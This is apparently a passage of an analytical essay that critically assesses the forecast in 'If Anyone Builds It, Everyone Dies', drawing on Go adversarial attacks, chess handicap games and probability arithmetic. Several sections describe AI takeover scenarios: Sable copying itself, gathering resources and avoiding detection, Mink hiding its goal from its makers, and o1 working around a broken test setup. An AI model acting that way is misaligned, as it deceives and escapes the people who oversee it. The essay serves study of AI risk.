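The parable comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Soares predict that superhuman AI built with methods like today's would kill everyone on Earth. They call an AI superhuman if it greatly exceeds every person at almost every kind of prediction and planning. Easy calls are about where things end up, and the only one they claim to make, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is that we would lose control of such a system. They don't claim to know when someone will build it, whether it will resemble today's language models, or by what steps it would defeat us. Adler explains in a review, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that they regard those as hard calls, which small differences in circumstances could change.

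Quirk quotes two of their examples in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* Nobody knows how you will choose your lottery numbers or which numbers will come up, but you will almost certainly lose. An ice cube in hot water will melt, although nobody could calculate the path of each molecule.

We can predict that a lottery ticket will lose and that ice will melt without attributing a goal to anything. Nearly all draws are losing ones, and nearly all the ways the molecules could move lead to melted ice. Most sequences of legal chess moves don't lead to a win for Kasparov, but his win is predictable because he selects the few that do. Yudkowsky and Soares use both kinds of reasoning when they argue that a superhuman AI would get what it wants, as Kasparov does, and that nearly everything it might want would be fatal to us, much as nearly every draw makes a lottery ticket lose.

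On a chessboard, the rules and the records supply nearly everything that Yudkowsky's inference about Kasparov needs. Outside it, a forecaster has to defend five premises:

1. The system pursues a stable goal.
2. The forecaster knows the goal, or the outcome she predicts would follow from most of the goals the system is likely to have.
3. The system's competence covers the case in question.
4. The goal is attainable against the opposition the system will meet.
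5. What the forecaster has learned about the system still holds in the new conditions.

### Will it keep one goal?

Stockfish tries to win throughout a game because its programmers built it to compare moves by the quality of the positions they lead to. Language models pursue aims less consistently. A new prompt can give them a new role, and Hägele and colleagues found that a model's errors became more random the longer it worked. A very capable system that drifts from one aim to another may not bring about any particular outcome. People also spend much of their time following habits and reacting to events.

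Yudkowsky and Soares reply that training for success produces persistence, because "wanting is an effective strategy for doing". They mean wanting in roughly Dennett's sense, so Stockfish wants to win if it behaves as though it does. Their evidence includes a security test in which OpenAI's o1 had to break into a server and retrieve hidden text. By mistake, nobody had started the server. The model found a way to start it so that it output the text directly.

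This is good evidence that training can make a system persist with a task despite an obstacle its makers didn't plan. But in the book's main scenario, copies of an AI called Sable work together to gather resources for a common end, and persistence within one task doesn't show that copies with different prompts would share an aim once their tasks were over. A forecaster can attribute a goal to a system for about as long as she has seen it persist. If it has kept to month-long projects, she has some basis for predicting what it will do on the next one, but very little for predicting what it will do over the next decade.

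### Predicting without knowing the goal

Many goals can fit the same behaviour, and a system can learn a goal that its makers didn't intend. Yudkowsky and Soares accept both points and add that the preferences of a mature AI would be practically impossible to predict. They therefore can't forecast the outcome from a known goal, as Yudkowsky did with Kasparov, and have to show that most goals would lead to the same outcome.

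Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Mink, an imaginary chatbot whose makers train it to keep users engaged. In the simplest version, Mink becomes superhuman and keeps people in cages, where they must chat with it and express delight. In a slightly more complex one, it prefers artificial partners and has no further use for people. In others, it comes to prefer strings of nonsense to conversation, or angry partners to happy ones. People do badly in every version, whatever Mink's goal. More generally, they argue that almost any ambitious goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials, and with nobody around who might build a rival.

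Someone can be surer of an agent's methods than of its aims. In Arbital's example, an engineer who found superconducting cables in a giant alien machine could conclude that they carry power efficiently, even without knowing what the power is for.

But "most goals" is a much less definite phrase than "most arrangements of molecules". Physicists count arrangements by a rule whose predictions have succeeded many times, but nobody has a tested rule for counting goals, and training doesn't pick goals at random. Whether nearly all goals turn out to be dangerous may depend on how they are counted. Many goals are also easy to satisfy. A system that wants only to finish translating a document would gain little from controlling the world's energy supply.

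Yudkowsky and Soares support their counting argument with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured creatures that left many descendants, yet it produced people who want fame, enlightenment or a theory of quantum gravity, and some who take vows of celibacy. The drives it gave people reliably led to more descendants only in the environment where those drives evolved. The analogy is a good reason to expect that an AI's goals will differ from those its makers intended, but a weaker reason to expect that the difference will be fatal, since most people still care for their children despite their other interests.

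A forecaster can divide the possible goals into groups and weigh them. Suppose she gives a 60% chance to open-ended goals, for which more resources are always better, and 40% to goals that the system could satisfy and then stop. If the chance of a disaster is 90% with the first kind and 5% with the second, the total is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 56%.

Nearly all of this comes from the open-ended goals. She would learn more by finding out how often training produces such goals than by refining her predictions of what a system with one would do.

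### Go programs that lose to amateurs

For several years the strongest programs at the board game Go had been far better than any human player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat one of the best of them, KataGo. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

The attacker won by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo, not by playing Go well. In Go, players capture stones by surrounding them. The attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't seem to detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. Amateurs see the danger in time, so they can beat the attacker easily. People can also learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of Wang's co-authors,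 used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top Go program without computer help during play.

KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle because they rank all players on a single scale. A forecaster who relied on them would have considered KataGo nearly certain to beat the attacker, but KataGo lost almost every game.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions that showed the trick. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each:

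| Defence | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on positions that show the trick | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against new attackers | 81% |
| A different kind of neural network | 78% |

Some defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same trick. Go also favours the defence, since its rules never change and the programs had learned by playing against opponents.

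The results show that a system can be superhuman on average and still fail in cases that a child could understand, but people couldn't necessarily count on finding such a weakness in time. The attackers played huge numbers of training games against a version of KataGo that couldn't learn from its losses. Developers can test an AI system in a similar way before they release it. But someone facing a system already acting in the world would have few attempts, and the system might change its behaviour after the first.

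A weakness also matters only if someone can steer the contest towards it. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* supports this with positions that people understand and Stockfish misjudges. Stockfish still beats everyone, because such positions rarely come up in its games. The paper argues that an AI system likewise needn't surpass us at everything to defeat us in a struggle for control. This is a fair reply to anyone who takes a few odd failures as proof of safety. But it leaves forecasters with the difficult task of judging how the system will do in the contest that matters, and its average performance across all contests may be a poor guide to that.

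### Playing without a queen

Competence doesn't guarantee success if the task is hard enough or the opponent has enough advantages. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against another perfect player. A chess grandmaster with a lone king can't beat a beginner who has all sixteen pieces.

titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tried to find out how large an advantage a casual player needs against Stockfish. In an even game, titotal put the chance of winning at about 1 in 1.3 million. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won by a simple method. By the usual count of what pieces are worth, the human began with 39 points against 30. Exchanging all the bishops and knights would leave 27 against 18, which turns a 30% advantage into a 50% one and leaves the program fewer pieces to set traps with. When Stockfish started without its two bishops instead,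 titotal lost the first game and won the second.

One reader had given titotal a 1% chance against a Stockfish with no queen, and 0.2% against one with no bishops. The reader had underestimated how well a weaker player can adapt to a large advantage. He also pointed out that Stockfish's evaluation network had never trained on such positions, which can't arise in a normal game. Stockfish therefore had two handicaps in the experiment, missing pieces and a lack of relevant skill, and a program trained to play without a queen might do much better.

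Kraus (2025) raises the same question about the world at large in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, saying that one of the questions the book leaves open is whether a hostile AI would succeed. People start with all the factories, armies and power stations, which must be an advantage at least as large as an extra queen in chess.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI wouldn't have to attack from its starting position. A chess player can't add pieces to the board, but an AI could earn money, persuade people to work for it and copy itself before anyone knew there was a contest. Arbital illustrates the general point with a novice who can't predict a chess program's moves but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. People can't rule out actions of that kind when an agent acts in the wider world.

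Some things may remain out of reach for any intelligence. AI Impacts calculates that a pinball's path becomes unpredictable after about twelve bounces. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows roughly fivefold with each bounce, so after twelve it has grown by a factor of about 240 million (5¹²), enough to turn an atom-sized error into one the size of the discs the ball hits. An observer who could measure a thousand times more finely would gain only about four more bounces. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes a similar objection from the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, that more computation doesn't remove the limits on forecasting.

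But an agent rarely has to predict that far ahead. As a reader of *Belief in Intelligence* remarked, a person playing pinball can keep the ball out of the hole because she can use the flippers each time it comes down. The limit on prediction matters when an agent can't correct its course along the way.

The agent could also try several plans. In the book's scenario, Sable pursues many plans at once, and Yudkowsky and Soares repeatedly say that it doesn't matter which one works. If ten plans each have an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

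However, the plans may share a weakness. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people detect the system, in which case all ten plans fail, and that otherwise each plan has a 40% chance of success. Each plan still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now only about 50%. Adding another hundred plans would hardly raise it. Finding a flaw in one of Sable's schemes is therefore a weaker criticism than questioning something they all depend on. Sable needs to go undetected, or at least to avoid an organised response, and to stay well ahead of other AIs that might oppose it.

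### The first real opportunity

Before a system becomes superhuman, people can observe it only while it is too weak to defeat them. An agent with a hidden goal would have reason to behave well during that time. In the book, Mink tells its makers that it wants good conversations with people, because saying so keeps them satisfied. Such an agent's record would be no better a guide to its later behavior than the accountant's twenty years of honesty.

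Yudkowsky and Soares argue that because behaviour under old conditions is a poor guide to behaviour under new ones, tests can't reassure us, and humanity would have only one attempt with an actual superhuman system. But if they are right about the premise, past behaviour is a poor guide for pessimists too. The persistence that o1 showed in its security test, for example, may not carry over to new conditions. Likewise, someone who had watched our ancestors evolve for a million years would probably not have predicted contraception.

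They have to reply that some of their conclusions don't depend on the system's record. An agent's need for energy, for example, doesn't come from its training. This is true, but it concerns what would be useful to an agent with a given goal. The forecaster still needs evidence that the system has such a goal and will act on it.

How much the new conditions differ from the old depends on how quickly abilities grow. Clara Collier, reviewing the book for *Asterisk*, objected that much of its case depends on a sudden leap in ability, which it does little to defend. If systems improve by small steps, each version will meet conditions much like those its predecessor met, and people can correct their forecasts as they go. Small steps can still lead to a point where nobody can correct a mistake, but they give forecasters more evidence before then, including evidence about how often their earlier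 attributions failed.

### Multiplying the doubts

The forecast needs all five premises, so doubts about them add up even when each seems fairly safe. Suppose a forecaster considers three of them uncertain. She gives the first a probability of 0.7, the second 0.9 if the first is true, and the third 0.8 if the first two are true. The chance that all three hold is

0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.504.

If each of the five premises has a probability of 90%, multiplying them gives 59%, and if each has a probability of 80%, it gives 33%. Anyone who is 95% sure of the conclusion because of this argument must be about 99% sure of each premise, on average.

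Each later probability has to be conditional on the earlier premises being true. A system that keeps a stable goal for years is probably competent too, so a forecaster who estimated the two separately and multiplied would get too small a product. A sceptic could also divide one premise into ten parts and give each a reasonable-sounding 0.9, which would reduce almost any forecast to about 35%. If the probabilities are assigned carefully, the product should stay the same however finely someone divides the argument.

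Nor does the argument's failure mean that the outcome won't happen. Suppose there is a 10% chance of the same outcome if some premise is false, perhaps because people misuse the system. If the outcome is certain when all the premises hold, the total is

0.504 + 0.496 × 0.1 = 55%.

A 55% forecast is nearly useless for a chess game, but a far lower probability of everyone's death would be reason enough to act, as it would be for Ella's friends.

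### Extending a line on a graph

Another way to forecast AI is to measure progress over several years and assume that it continues. This requires no view about what any system wants. If systems can now complete tasks of length *L*₀, and that length doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months they should manage tasks of length

*L*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*).

Suppose the length is now 10 hours. If it doubles every four months, it will reach 80 hours in a year, and if it doubles every six months, 40 hours. After three years, the two assumptions give 5,120 and 640 hours. The length grows under both assumptions, but a small disagreement about the rate soon becomes a large disagreement about the length.

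In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that extending a trend line often works for a year or two. They don't use this method because a forecaster usually wants to know what will happen when the line reaches a certain height, and the trend doesn't show that. For example, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, has fallen smoothly for years, but nobody could have predicted which perplexity goes with which strength at chess. Nobody knows where on the graph a system becomes able to kill everyone, either.

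The objection is weaker against measures in units that people understand. A time horizon of 80 hours refers to tasks that take a skilled person about two working weeks. But any uncertainty in the measurement carries over to the forecast. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was more than six times as long when it excluded attempts to cheat as when it counted them as failures. If horizons double every four months, that choice alone shifts the forecast date of any later milestone by more than ten months.

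Attributing a goal to a system helps us predict what it will try to do, but not what it will be able to do. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have to assume a very high level of competence, and a trend is one of the few ways to estimate when a system might reach it. But we can use a trend to predict only what a system will be able to do if someone sets it to work. Someone with only the trend could predict that a system will soon be able to break into a bank's computers without having any idea whether it will.

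Where the two methods predict the same thing, extrapolating the trend has an important practical advantage. Within months, a forecaster can compare the prediction with public results, measure the error, and learn how much to trust the next estimate. The forecast that a superhuman AI would get what it wants has no intermediate results of its own to check. The closest substitute is to make many smaller forecasts of the same form, about systems that are superhuman at something limited, and count how many come true. That count would have to include KataGo's losses as well as its thousands of wins.

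### Dennett's worry about AI

In his later years, Dennett thought people were more likely to overrate machines than to underrate them. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he accepted that an AI with a mind like ours was possible in principle, but thought it would cost too much and give us nothing we needed. He feared that people would overestimate how much their machines understood and hand them authority far beyond their competence, but he did not expect machines to take charge by outwitting us. By early 2025, executives at several AI companies were saying that they planned to build superhuman systems. His guess about what people would think worth the money therefore looks wrong now, but his fear about misplaced authority doesn't depend on that guess.

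In *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, Daniel Dennett wrote that people, including experts, find it almost impossible not to take the intentional stance towards anything that talks sensibly to them. He wanted the law to forbid companies from passing off chatbots as people.

This is a warning about his own method. If fluent conversation triggers the stance whether or not people choose to adopt it, they will attribute goals to a system before they have evidence that those goals predict its behavior. They may also judge the system's competence by its fluency, and a forecast about a superhuman system depends on its competence more than anything else. A program that explains Go well may still fail to see that its ring of stones is about to be captured.

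Yudkowsky worries that people will think a machine can't do something merely because they can't see how, while Dennett worries that they will think it can because it sounds as though it could. Both mistakes come from judging competence by impressions, and a forecaster can guard against them by checking how the system has performed on that kind of task against opponents who were trying to make it fail.
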